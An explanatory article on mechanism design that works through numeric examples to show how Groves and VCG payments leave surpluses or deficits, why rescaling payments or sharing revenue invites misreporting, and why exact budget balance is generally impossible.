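# Budget balance and truthfulness when a mechanism rescales its payments

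## Truthful payments and the budget they leave

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and computer science, studies how to write rules for a group decision when each person knows something the organiser does not, such as what a thing is worth to them or what it would cost them to supply it. The organiser has to ask, and people may lie if it benefits them. According to Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, the name took hold after papers that Leonid Hurwicz published in 1972 and 1973. Those papers also introduced incentive compatibility, the requirement that following the rules honestly be in each person's own interest. The best-known way to meet this requirement is to charge or pay each participant an amount that makes honesty their best choice, but these amounts seldom add up to zero, or to whatever total the organiser has to meet.

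### What people want from a mechanism

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and a payment for each of them. The outcome can be almost anything: who gets a painting, whether a town builds a library, which of several firms repairs a road. A report is what a participant tells the mechanism about their own values for the possible outcomes, and nothing guarantees that it is true. A payment is positive when the participant hands money over and negative when the participant receives it. Roth (2025), in *Auction Design*, follows the usual convention and takes a participant's utility to be value minus payment:

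uᵢ = vᵢ(a) − pᵢ

Here a is the outcome, vᵢ(a) is participant i's true value for that outcome, and pᵢ is what i pays. The formula assumes that each payment reduces a participant's benefit by exactly the amount paid, and that nobody is short of cash. These assumptions are mild for an evening's use of a car but serious for radio spectrum.

A mechanism is efficient if it chooses the outcome with the highest total value to the participants. Payments do not count toward that total, so an efficient mechanism can still leave people poor. A mechanism satisfies voluntary participation if nobody who reports truthfully ends up worse off than if they had stayed out. The strict form requires this whatever the others report, while a looser form requires it only on average, for someone who knows their own value and has to guess everyone else's.

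Truthfulness comes in two strengths. A mechanism is truthful in dominant strategies (or strategyproof) if reporting one's true value is best whatever the others report. It is truthful in expectation (or Bayesian incentive compatible) if reporting truthfully is best on average, given that the others are honest and that participants share beliefs about one another's values. Parkes, Kalagnanam and Eso (2001) point out in *Achieving Budget-Balance with Vickrey-Based Payment Schemes in Exchanges* that the stronger guarantee lets participants skip all strategic reasoning about each other. The weaker guarantee can fail for a participant who misjudges how likely the others' values are or suspects another participant of lying.

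Exact budget balance means that payments sum to zero, or to a stated target, for every set of reports. No deficit is a weaker condition, under which payments never sum to less than zero but may leave money over. An organiser can also require either condition only on average. A mechanism that gains 100 on Monday and loses 100 on Tuesday balances on average, but an organiser with no reserves on Tuesday cannot cover that day's loss.

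### The Groves payment

The payment rule at the centre of this literature comes from *Incentives in Teams* (1973), in which Groves studied a firm rather than a market. The head of a conglomerate has to coordinate semi-autonomous divisions, but a manager who cares only about their own division's results may gain by sending headquarters false information. Groves looked for pay rules that would make every manager want what the head wants, while requiring the head to know only what the managers report.

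In present-day notation, the mechanism picks the outcome a* with the highest total reported value. Write W₋ᵢ(a) for the total value that everybody except i reports for outcome a. Participant i then pays

pᵢ = hᵢ − W₋ᵢ(a*)

The first part, hᵢ, is the Groves term, which can be any amount that depends only on the others' reports. The second part credits i with the total value the others report for the chosen outcome.

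The proof that this makes honesty a dominant strategy takes a few lines. Put the payment into the utility formula:

uᵢ = vᵢ(a*) + W₋ᵢ(a*) − hᵢ

Participant i has no influence on hᵢ, and the others' reports fix W₋ᵢ for each outcome. So i's report can affect i's utility only by changing which outcome the mechanism picks. Participant i's utility is highest at the outcome that maximises i's true value plus the others' reported values. The mechanism picks the outcome that maximises i's *reported* value plus the others' reported values. If i reports truthfully, these two sums are identical, so no other report can give i a higher utility. This holds whether or not the others report truthfully.

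The choice of Groves term settles who ends up paying whom. If hᵢ is zero for everyone, the mechanism hands out money on a grand scale, since each participant collects the whole of the others' reported value. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment (VCG payment for short, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Groves) sets hᵢ to the highest total value the others could have reached if i had stayed away. That gives

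pᵢ = (others' best total without i) − (others' total with i)

which is the loss that i's presence causes the others. Under this rule a participant's utility comes to the total value with i present minus the best total without i, or what i adds to the group. When nobody can be harmed by an outcome and i's arrival takes no options away, that figure is never negative, so voluntary participation holds in every case.

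### Money left over

Three housemates own a car together and must decide who gets it on Friday night, an everyday example of the problem from Cavallo (2006), *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*. Let the evening's use be worth 9 to the first housemate, 6 to the second and 1 to the third, values taken from an auction example in Odahara (2026), *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*. If all three bid honestly, the first gets the car, and the VCG payments are as follows.

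| Housemate's bid | Others' best total without this housemate | Others' total with this housemate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

This is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Lying does not help. The first housemate pays 6 after any bid above 6, and would forgo a gain of 3 by bidding below 6. The second housemate could win the car only by bidding more than 9, and would then pay 9 for something worth 6 to them. If winners paid their own bids instead, the first housemate would have good reason to bid just over 6 and hope to win.

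In an ordinary auction the payment of 6 would go to the seller, but here the bidders are the owners and nobody is entitled to keep it. If the money leaves the house, the three housemates together gain 9 in value and lose 6 in money, for a net gain of 3. Drawing lots, with no payments, would have given them a third of their combined value of 16 on average, or about 5.3. An efficient and truthful mechanism can therefore leave its users worse off than a random draw. Splitting the 6 equally would give the second housemate a reason to bid more, because that housemate's bid sets the payment and so raises their own refund.

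Surpluses also arise outside auctions. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) studies groups that decide whether to build something everyone can use, such as a bridge. For example, a club of three might consider a repair that costs 9, or 3 per member, and is worth 7, 2 and 1 to them. The total value of 10 exceeds the cost, so the efficient decision is to go ahead. But the second and third members would together rather keep their 6 than have a repair worth 3 to them, so the first member's presence costs them 3. The first member therefore makes a VCG payment of 3 on top of the ordinary share. The shares already cover the repair, so the extra 3 is surplus.

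### Money missing

With trade, the mechanism runs a deficit instead of a surplus. Suppose a seller can supply an object at a cost of 4 and a buyer values it at 10. Trade is efficient and creates a gain of 6. The buyer's presence costs the seller 4, so the buyer pays 4. Without the seller there is no object, so the seller's presence gives the buyer something worth 10. The loss the seller causes is therefore minus 10, and the seller receives 10. The mechanism takes in 4 and pays out 10, and someone must cover the difference of 6.

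Each trader faces a price determined by the other's report, so neither gains by lying. Each also receives the full gain of 6, but the trade creates only 6 in total, so the mechanism runs a deficit of 6. If the buyer paid the seller 7, the budget would balance, but each trader's report would then affect their own price. *When Walras meets Vickrey* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2022) gives the general rule for one buyer and one seller whose values lie in the same range: whenever trade is efficient, the VCG deficit equals the entire gain from trade, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's.

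The housemates' payments went in the opposite direction because the car was already there. When people compete for something that is already available, each person can only reduce what the others get, so VCG charges them. VCG pays sellers because they supply something of value.

The size of the deficit depends on the market. In *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026) consider a buyer's value and a seller's cost that are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The VCG deficit is largest, at 1, when the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's cost is 0, while the average over all cases, including those without trade, is one sixth. For markets with many buyers and sellers of identical goods, each trading a single unit, Delacrétaz and colleagues show that the deficit equals the difference between the highest and lowest market-clearing prices, multiplied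 by the number of units traded.

Bundles can make the deficit much larger. In an example from Parkes and colleagues, one seller offers item A for $10, another offers item B for $5, and two buyers want the pair, at $51 and $40. The efficient trade gives both items to the first buyer and creates $36 of value. The trade needs both sellers, so each receives the asking price plus the full $36, which comes to $46 for A and $41 for B. The buyer pays $40, so the market maker loses $47, more than the value the trade created.

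Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, imagined a public marketing agency that buys a commodity from every seller and sells it to every buyer on terms that reward honest reports. He saw that the agency would have to pay sellers more than it took from buyers. Taxes to cover the difference would have costs of their own, so he doubted that the full scheme could ever be justified. He also considered cheaper versions, but thought that all of them either needed outside information about the right price or brought back a direct incentive to misreport.

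### Who needs the books to balance

Not everybody wants the budget to balance. An art dealer, for example, is happy with a surplus. In a footnote on profit-sharing, Groves saw no reason why managers' compensation should add up to a fixed share of the firm's payoff, because the compensation could be read as a score rather than as cash.

A clearing house, by contrast, passes money between buyers and sellers, and Odahara notes that law, a charter or accounting rules may forbid it to keep any. Deficits are also a problem for it. Le and colleagues observe that a regulated marketplace, a procurement platform or a public agency may be willing to bear some cost for efficient trade, but typically cannot cover unlimited losses.

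The objection to a surplus in a club or a household is that it wastes the members' money. The housemates could send the 6 to a charity that none of them cares about and everybody would still bid honestly, but they would pay two thirds of the car's value just to allocate it well.

A fund with a fixed budget must keep its total payments within that budget, rather than make them sum to zero. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (2025) treats this kind of problem, in which the budget is public and the participants' costs are private. Suppose a fund has 60 to spend on one job, and two contractors could do it at costs of 40 and 70. The VCG payment to the cheaper contractor is 70, the cost of the next-best alternative. The fund has enough to cover that contractor's cost, but not the payment that gives the contractor an incentive to report it truthfully.

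If a rich backer were willing to absorb these differences, whether profit or loss, there would be no conflict. Most organisers have no such backer, and impossibility theorems show that no choice of Groves term balances the budget in general, so they have to relax one of their requirements.

The housemates could give up exact balance by accepting a rule that returns most of the 6 to them and gives up the rest, which preserves the efficient outcome and dominant-strategy truthfulness. Or they could give up some efficiency, for instance by excluding one housemate from getting the car and giving that person the money; a market can similarly cancel a few worthwhile trades. An organiser who insists on both balance and efficiency can weaken the truthfulness guarantee, so that truthful reporting is best on average rather than whatever the others report. That guarantee depends on participants holding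 the beliefs the design assumes.

The remaining option is to compute truthful payments, rescale them to fit the budget once the reports are in, and accept some misreporting. Parkes and colleagues chose a version of this for their exchange, betting that traders who know little about each other's bids cannot fully exploit the opportunities it leaves to gain by misreporting.

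## Why rescaling payments destroys truthfulness

In a mechanism that is truthful in dominant strategies, a participant's report can affect their own payment only by changing the outcome. The payments for different outcomes must also differ by amounts that make an honest report lead to the outcome the participant likes best, taking the payment into account. Rescaling the payments breaks one or both of these conditions.

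### What a payment may depend on

Nisan, in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, proves that the two conditions are necessary and together sufficient. In the proof, one participant's report varies while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Suppose two of this participant's possible reports lead to the same outcome, one at a price of 5 and the other at 3. A participant whose honest report carries the price of 5 would save 2 by sending the other report. A truthful mechanism must therefore have a single price for each outcome, so the participant in effect faces a price list determined by the others' reports.

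Suppose an honest report leads to outcome a, but the participant would prefer outcome b at the listed prices. If some report leads to b, the participant will send that one instead. So the mechanism has to choose the outcome the participant would pick from the list. When both conditions hold, the participant gains nothing by lying, because every report leads to an outcome on the list at its listed price, and the honest report already leads to the best one. Economists call the single-price condition the taxation principle. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the idea at least to work by Hammond in 1979, and the name to Guesnerie in 1981.

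Groves payments meet both conditions. Write W(a) for the total value the others report for outcome a, and h for the Groves term. The price of outcome a is h − W(a), and the price difference between a and b is W(b) − W(a), which is what the others lose if the group chooses a instead of b. The Groves term is part of every price, so it cancels out of the difference. An organiser can therefore add any amount that depends only on the others' reports to a person's bill without changing that person's incentives. Multiplying the bill changes the price differences, and so changes the incentives.

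For a participant who can only win or lose, the list has two entries, one for winning and one for losing. Nisan shows that if losers pay nothing, a winner must pay exactly the critical value, which is the lowest bid that would still have won. In the second-price auction, this is the highest bid among the other participants.

### Halving the price

Suppose the three housemates, who value using their car for the evening at 9, 6 and 1, think the second price of 6 is too high and decide to charge the winner half the second-highest bid. If they still bid honestly, the winner pays 3.

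The housemate who values the car at 6 now has a reason to lie, because a bid just above 9 would win it for 4.50, a gain of 1.50. A housemate's bid still affects their own payment only by determining whether they win, but the winner now pays half the critical value instead of the full critical value that truthfulness requires.

Let M be the highest bid among a housemate's rivals. A housemate who wins pays M/2, so one with value v gains from winning exactly when M is below 2v. A bid of 2v wins in exactly those cases. Bidding twice one's value is therefore a dominant strategy under the halved price, just as bidding one's value was under the full price. The bids become 18, 12 and 2, and the winner pays half of 12, which is 6, the same amount as under the full price with truthful bids.

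The same happens to every Groves mechanism, however many outcomes it chooses among. When all payments are multiplied by a constant k, a participant's utility for outcome a becomes v(a) + kW(a) − kh, and the outcome that maximises this also maximises v(a)/k + W(a). The mechanism maximises the participant's reported value plus W(a), so the participant should report v(a)/k. If everyone does this, all reports are multiplied by 1/k, the mechanism picks the same outcome as before, and each VCG payment is 1/k times the old one. Multiplying by k then restores the original amount.

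Rescaling payments doesn't remove a deficit any more than it removes a surplus. In the trade between a seller with a cost of 4 and a buyer with a value of 10, the organiser was short by 6. If the organiser halves both payments, the seller reports 8 and the buyer reports 20. The buyer then pays half of 8, the seller receives half of 20, and the organiser is still short by 6.

All this assumes that everyone adjusts their bid to the rule. If only the housemate with value 6 does, the bids are 9, 12 and 1. That housemate wins the car for 4.50, and the household loses 3 in value because the car should have gone to the housemate who values it at 9. A constant factor therefore neither helps nor harms when everyone adjusts to it, but it does harm when only some people do.

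Bidders cancel price cuts in a similar way in auctions that were never truthful. Alcobendas and Bax (2024), in *Pre- and Post-Auction Discounts in First-Price Auctions*, study the format now standard in online advertising, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Without a discount, three bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 bid two thirds of their values in equilibrium. Alcobendas and Bax let the seller take a fraction r off a winner's price and assume that values are uniform between 0 and 1 − r. Equilibrium bids rise by the factor 1/(1 − r). With a discount of one half, the three bidders would bid four thirds of their values and pay two thirds, the same fraction as without a discount.

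### Sharing the revenue equally

The housemates might instead charge the winner the full price of 6 and return the money in three equal rebates of 2, which balances the budget exactly. The winner then pays a net 4, for a gain of 5, and the other two gain 2 each.

But the second-highest bid now sets the rebates too. If the housemate with value 6 bids 8.90, the first housemate still wins, and pays 8.90. Each rebate rises from 2 to about 2.97. The winner funds this increase of 0.97 for each of the other two housemates, so the winner's gain falls from 5 to about 3.07. The housemate with value 1 could have raised the rebates in the same way by bidding 8.90.

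The single-price condition fails here. The bidder loses the auction with a bid of either 6 or 8.90, but receives a different amount of money for each. An equal rebate would do no harm if it were 2 regardless of the bids, but then it would match the revenue only by chance. Designers who want to return money without disturbing incentives therefore make each rebate independent of the recipient's own bid, as *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) does when it searches for good rebate rules.

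Bidding up the price is risky for someone who does not know the highest bid. If the second housemate had overshot and bid 9.10, they would have won the car at a price of 9, received a rebate of 3, and paid a net 6 for something worth 6 to them. They would have gained nothing, compared with 2 from an honest bid.

How far people should go depends on what they believe about the others. Suppose each housemate thinks the others' values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. There is then an equilibrium in which everyone bids a quarter of the way from their own value up to 10:

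b(v) = v + (10 − v)/4

To check it, let a housemate with value v bid as though their value were z, and consider a slightly higher z. The increase can turn a narrow loss into a narrow win, which changes the housemate's utility by v − b(z), after allowing for the rebates. It can also raise the price in cases where the bid comes second, and one third of that increase returns to the bidder. Weighting the two effects by their probabilities gives a total proportional to

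v − b(z) + (10 − z)/4 = v − z

This is positive while z is below v and negative once z is above it, so bidding according to one's true v is best.

The housemates' bids are then 9.25, 7 and 3.25. The price is 7 and each housemate gets a rebate of about 2.33. The budget balances and the outcome is efficient, but nobody has reported their true value. The result also depends on what the housemates believe about each other. One who thinks the others' values are at most 7, or that the others are bidding honestly, will bid a different amount, and the car may not go to the housemate who values it most.

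### Shrinking the Vickrey discounts

In markets, the usual proposal is to rescale traders' Vickrey discounts rather than their payments. A trader's Vickrey discount is how much better the VCG payment is for them than the price they reported. It equals the total surplus from trade minus the best surplus the market could have reached without that trader.

In the four-trader exchange from Parkes and colleagues, the sellers ask 10 for item A and 5 for item B, and the buyers bid 51 and 40 for the pair. The efficient trade creates a surplus of 36. No trade can happen without both sellers, so each seller's discount is the whole 36. Without the winning buyer, the other buyer would have bought the pair, creating a surplus of 25, so the winning buyer's discount is 11.

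The discounts total 36 + 36 + 11 = 83, but the market maker has only the surplus of 36 to pay them from, which leaves the VCG deficit of 47.

Parkes, Kalagnanam and Eso (2001), in *Achieving Budget-Balance with Vickrey-Based Payment Schemes in Combinatorial Exchanges*, a longer report on the same work, compare several ways to divide the available surplus. One of them, the Fractional rule, pays every trader the same share of their Vickrey discount:

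m = surplus / sum of the Vickrey discounts

Cutting every trader's discount by the same proportion keeps the discounts as close as possible to the Vickrey discounts, if distance is measured by squaring each trader's shortfall, dividing by that trader's Vickrey discount and adding up the results. At the minimum, an extra dollar of discount must reduce this total by the same amount whichever trader receives it, which happens when each shortfall is the same fraction of the trader's Vickrey discount. The rule also never charges a buyer more than their bid or pays a seller less than their ask, so an honest trader cannot lose by taking part.

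In the exchange, m is 36/83, or about 0.434.

| Trader | Vickrey discount | VCG payment | Payment under the Fractional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of A, asks 10 | 36 | receives 46 | receives 25.6 |
| Seller of B, asks 5 | 36 | receives 41 | receives 20.6 |
| Winning buyer, bids 51 | 11 | pays 40 | pays 46.2 |
| Losing buyer, bids 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Market maker's balance | | −47 | 0 |

The budget balances, but the buyer can pay less than 46.2 by bidding below 51, which is what the pair is worth to the buyer. Suppose the buyer bids 41, which still beats the rival's 40. The surplus and each seller's discount fall to 26, and the buyer's discount falls to 1. The factor becomes 26/53, about 0.491, and the buyer pays 41 − 0.49, or about 40.5. The lower bid raises the buyer's gain from about 4.8 to about 10.5.

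Parkes and colleagues prove that no bid could have raised the winning buyer's payoff above 11, because a trader who receives at most the full Vickrey discount can never do better than an honest trader does under VCG. This limit holds for the Fractional rule and for most of the alternatives they consider. The winning buyer could therefore gain at most about 6.2 by lying, and gets most of that by bidding 41.

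The sellers can gain more by lying. If the seller of A asks 45 instead of 10 while the others stay honest, the trade still goes ahead with a surplus of 1. All three discounts are 1, the factor is one third, and the seller receives about 45.3 instead of 25.6. The seller of B can gain in the same way. But if both try it, their asking prices add up to far more than 51, so there is no trade and the group loses the whole surplus of 36. Even if each seller adds only 20, the trade fails because the asks of 30 and 25 total more than 51.

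To see how far a trader should go, take a buyer with true value v who bids b, and let x be the buyer's critical value. In the exchange, x is 40. A winning buyer's Vickrey discount is b − x. With the factor held at m, the buyer pays

b − m(b − x) = (1 − m)b + mx

When m is 1, the buyer pays x, as under VCG, and the bid has no effect on the price. When m is 0, the buyer pays their bid. When m is between 0 and 1, lowering the bid by a dollar lowers the price by 1 − m dollars, as long as the buyer still wins. The same outcome therefore has many possible prices, which violates the first condition.

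A buyer who knew x would bid just above it. Parkes and colleagues consider one who knows only that x is equally likely to lie anywhere between v − d and v + d. Let the buyer shade by s, so that b = v − s. The buyer wins when x falls below v by more than s. If it falls below v by some amount y, the buyer's gain is (1 − m)s + my. Adding this up over all values of y from s to d gives the expected gain:

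[(1 − m)s(d − s) + m(d² − s²)/2] / 2d

The derivative of the part in square brackets is (1 − m)(d − 2s) − ms. It is zero at

s = (1 − m)d / (2 − m)

The buyer does not shade its bid when m is 1, but shades it by d/2 when m is 0. At the exchange's factor of 36/83, the best shading is about 0.36d. If the buyer thinks x lies between 40 and 62, so that d is 11, its best bid is about 47.0 rather than its true value of 51. Shading to that bid raises its expected gain from about 1.19 to 1.76.

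The shading also prevents worthwhile trades. An honest buyer in this model wins whenever x is below v, but one who shades by 0.36d loses in 36 percent of those cases. Even a mild cut in the discounts leads to some shading. When m is 0.9, the best shading is still about 9 percent of d.

The formula describes one buyer's decision, not a full equilibrium. Parkes and colleagues assume that the buyer's bid does not affect the factor, and that the budget has to balance only on average, so that the factor can be known before anyone bids. If the other traders also shade, the range of x changes, and the formula does not give the new range.

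### Splitting a fixed prize by score

People who pay for forecasts face a version of the same problem. A scoring rule turns a reported probability and the actual result into a score. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

The quadratic score is one example. It equals 1 minus the squared error, where the error is the distance between the reported probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For someone who believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is

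1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

Its derivative is 2(q − p), so the best report is p = q.

An organiser who pays a dollar per point does not know in advance what the forecasts will cost. To stay within a budget, the organiser can instead announce a fixed prize and divide it in proportion to the scores. A fund does much the same when it scales down its matching grants to fit a fixed pot, because it also divides by a total.

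Suppose Ana believes an event has a 70 percent chance, and her only rival, Ben, reports 50 percent. Ben scores 0.75 whether or not the event happens. Ana's share of the prize is S/(S + 0.75), where S is her score.

| Ana's report | Her share if the event happens | Her share if it does not | Her expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54.8% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| 62.5% | 53.4% | 44.8% | 50.8% |

Ana does best by reporting about 62.5 percent. Her share grows at the rate 0.75/(S + 0.75)² per point of her score S, so an extra point is worth more to her when her score is low. Her score is low when the event does not happen, and she therefore limits her error in that case more than an honest report would.

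If an error counts with weight w₁ when the event happens and w₀ when it does not, the best quadratic report is

p = qw₁ / (qw₁ + (1 − q)w₀)

When Ana reports 62.5 percent, a point is worth about 1.4 times as much to her if the event does not happen. The formula then gives 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 1.4) = 0.625, which matches her report, so she has no reason to change it further.

Ana gains only about 0.3 percent of the prize by misreporting, so she may not bother. But an error of seven and a half points may matter a good deal to a client who needs the probability. The client cannot correct for it without knowing what Ana expected Ben to report, since even the direction of the error depends on the rival. If Ben had reported 99 percent, he would have scored almost nothing in the case where the event does not happen. Ana would then take nearly the whole prize in that case even with a mediocre score,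 so she would do best by exaggerating to about 81 percent.

Paying Ana her score minus Ben's, and Ben his score minus Ana's, would balance just as exactly. Both would also stay honest, because neither can affect the amount subtracted from their own score.

Unequal weights can also come from a multiplier that no forecaster controls. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found a case in the scoring of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and several related platforms, which multiplied a forecaster's squared error by the fraction of the question's lifetime during which the forecaster had a prediction in place. Suppose a question stays open for a year unless the event happens, and the event has a 10 percent chance of happening in the first two weeks and no chance after that. If it happens, the question closes early and those two weeks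 count as its entire lifetime. If it does not, they count as 2 weeks out of 52. An error in the first two weeks therefore weighs 26 times as much if the event happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10 percent does best by reporting 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/26), or about 74 percent.

Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the forecasts started out too high, which this rule would reward. They doubt that the forecasters did it on purpose, and one question is not much evidence.

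Giving the whole prize to whoever has the best score distorts reports more severely. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) constructs a contest in which one forecaster's probability of winning is 0.2 if they report honestly and 0.8 if they misreport a single event. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a less contrived contest with five questions, 30 other participants and prizes for the top three places. A forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3 percent when distorting two forecasts.

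### The size of the factor and a participant's influence on it

In all four cases, rescaling the payments gives people a reason to misreport, but it can do so in two ways. The scaling factor can be the wrong size, so that a participant would gain by lying even if nobody could change the factor. A participant may also be able to change the factor, or the pool of money behind it, through their own report.

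Halving the second price destroys truthfulness only because it changes the size of the payment. The factor is one half whatever anyone bids, yet bidders still have reason to bid twice what the car is worth to them. With the forecasting prize, a constant factor does no harm. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* divides proper scores by a constant to fit them into a standard range, and they remain proper. Ana's score is all she gets from the contest, so her best report is the same at ten cents a point as at a dollar a point. A bidder also cares about the car, and changing the price changes the balance between the car and the payment. Ana is tempted to misreport because her own score is part of the total by which the organiser divides. The housemates' equal rebates likewise tempt them only because a bid can enlarge the pot.

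Both effects are present in the exchange. The buyer saves about 5.72 by bidding 41 instead of 51. If the factor had stayed at 36/83, the saving would have been 5.66. So nearly all of the saving comes from the size of the factor, and only about 0.06 comes from the buyer raising it to 0.491. Changing the factor works against the seller of A, who falsely asks 45. That report lowers the factor to one third, so the seller receives 45.33 instead of the 45.43 that the old factor would have given.

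The two effects also behave differently as a group grows. Among 100 forecasters, 99 of whom report 50 percent, Ana's score is a tiny part of the total, and her best report is about 69.8 percent, almost what she believes. With n housemates and the same kind of beliefs as before, the equilibrium overbid under equal rebates is 1/(n + 1) of the distance from a housemate's value to the top of the range, so it also shrinks as n grows. But in an auction with a thousand bidders, bidders still do best to double their bids if the second price is halved. In an exchange, adding traders reduces the shading only if it brings m closer to 1 or reduces uncertainty about the critical value.

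An organiser can remove everyone's influence on the factor by announcing it before the reports come in. The market maker could promise each trader 36/83 of their Vickrey discount, whatever the reports. The buyer would still have reason to shade, since this is the situation for which Parkes and colleagues derived their formula. The budget would also no longer balance exactly. If the buyer bid 41, the promised discounts would total about 23 and the surplus would be 26, so the market maker would keep about 3 that belonged to the traders.

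## Why no other correction removes the conflict

Multiplying truthful payments by a factor fails to keep people honest and balance the budget, and in general so does any other formula if the mechanism must also be efficient and truthful in dominant strategies. On most sets of possible values, these requirements let the organiser choose only the Groves term, which is the part of each person's payment that depends only on other people's reports. In general, no choice of this term balances the budget.

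### Groves payments are the only candidates

A truthful mechanism sets a list of prices for each participant, one for each outcome, and efficiency fixes the differences between those prices. Suppose the group is choosing between a and b, and the others lose a total of 3 if it picks a instead of b. Efficiency then requires a whenever the participant values a over b by more than 3. If a costs the participant 5 more than b, someone who values a over b by 4 will send a report that leads to b, and the group loses 1 in value. The price difference therefore has to be exactly 3, the loss to the others. Prices that meet this requirement are Groves payments, up to an amount that the participant's own report cannot change.

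The argument needs a participant who might value a at 4 more than b. If every possible difference in value lay below 3 or above 5, a price difference of 5 would do no harm. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) proves that only Groves payments work when people may hold any values. *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) extends the result to any set of valuations in which a smooth path connects each valuation to every other. This includes every convex set, meaning a set that contains all weighted averages of its members.

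Holmström's proof starts from a Groves payment plus a bonus that may depend on the participant's own report. As the participant's true valuation moves along the path, the honest report must always maximise the total value, because the mechanism is efficient, and the total value plus the bonus, because the mechanism is truthful. A small change from the honest report therefore has no first-order effect on either quantity, so it has none on the bonus. Holmström also rules out jumps, so the bonus is constant along the whole path and is part of the Groves term.

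### The test for exact balance

Let V be the highest total value the group can reach, given everyone's reports. Groves payments credit each of the n participants with the value the others get, so each person's value enters the sum n − 1 times. The payments add up to the sum of the Groves terms minus (n − 1)V. They balance for every set of reports only if

(n − 1)V = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

where h₁ does not depend on participant 1's report, h₂ does not depend on participant 2's, and so on. A target other than zero only adds a constant.

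Two neighbours have each put 0.5 into a fund for a lamp that costs 1. If they don't buy it, each takes 0.5 back. The lamp is worth either 0 or 1 to each of them.

| Lamp's value to the first neighbour | Lamp's value to the second | Highest total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

With two neighbours, the condition is V = h₁(v₂) + h₂(v₁). The two cases in which the neighbours agree use each of the numbers h₁(0), h₁(1), h₂(0) and h₂(1) once, and so do the two cases in which they disagree. The highest total values must therefore have the same sum in both pairs of cases. But they sum to 1 + 2 = 3 when the neighbours agree and 1 + 1 = 2 when they disagree, so no choice of h₁ and h₂ satisfies the condition.

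VCG payments leave a surplus of 0.5 whenever the neighbours disagree. Other Groves terms can spread this error across the four cases, but at least one case always misses balance by at least 0.25.

If 0 and 1 were the only possible values, the neighbours could avoid the conflict by buying the lamp only when both want it and making no further payments. Neither would gain by lying, and they would lose no value, because buying and not buying are worth the same when they disagree. This rule fails once values in between are possible. If the lamp is worth 0.4 to one neighbour and 0.8 to the other, they should buy it, but the first would rather have 0.5 back. When any value from 0 to 1 is possible, Holmström's theorem leaves only Groves payments, and those already fail at the four combinations in the table.

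For more people, we pick two possible reports for each person and list every combination. V gets a plus sign where an even number of people have switched from their first report to their second, and a minus sign where an odd number have. Balance requires the signed values to sum to zero, because a person's Groves term stays the same when only that person switches, so it cancels in pairs. *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2018) takes this test from earlier work by Walker.

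The three housemates fail it too. Each can report their true value for the car (9, 6 or 1) or 0. The combinations with one or three true values give 9 + 6 + 1 + 9 = 25, while those with none or two give 0 + 9 + 9 + 6 = 24.

The imbalance can be arbitrarily large if values have no limit. In Yi and colleagues' construction, three people each value a project at either 100 or −300. The project is worth doing only if all three like it. In every other combination the group drops it, which creates no value. If no outside money comes in, the signed sum implies that the group loses at least 150 in one of those combinations. Multiplying all the values by ten multiplies this loss by ten, while the value created in those combinations stays at zero. A rule that allowed waste in proportion to the value created would therefore still be too strict.

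Balance fails at more than a few unusual combinations of values. *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions* (Walker, 1980) showed that for a broad class of problems, every strategyproof mechanism falls short of the best outcome at virtually every combination of values, counting wasted money as a shortfall.

### When balance is possible

A group can still balance its budget if V can be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one person's report, since the organiser can then put each part into the Groves term of a person whose report it leaves out.

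*Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* has an example in which this works, although the lectures use it to show VCG's waste. Archie, Betty and Veronica are planning a party, and their ideal numbers of guests are 20, 40 and 60. A party with y guests is worth ay − y²/2 to a host whose ideal number is a. The efficient number is the average, 40. Without Archie, the other two would have invited 50 guests. Inviting 40 instead lowers their combined value by 100, so Archie pays 100. Veronica also pays 100, Betty pays nothing, and 200 is left over.

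For three such hosts, the VCG surplus is always one twelfth of the sum of the squared differences between each pair's ideal numbers:

((20 − 40)² + (40 − 60)² + (20 − 60)²) / 12 = 200

Each squared difference involves two hosts, so the third can receive it without any effect on that person's incentives.

| Host | Ideal number of guests | VCG payment | Rebate | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archie | 20 | 100 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
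| Betty | 40 | 0 | 133.3 | −133.3 |
| Veronica | 60 | 100 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

With only two hosts, the surplus depends on the difference between them and there is no third person to take it.

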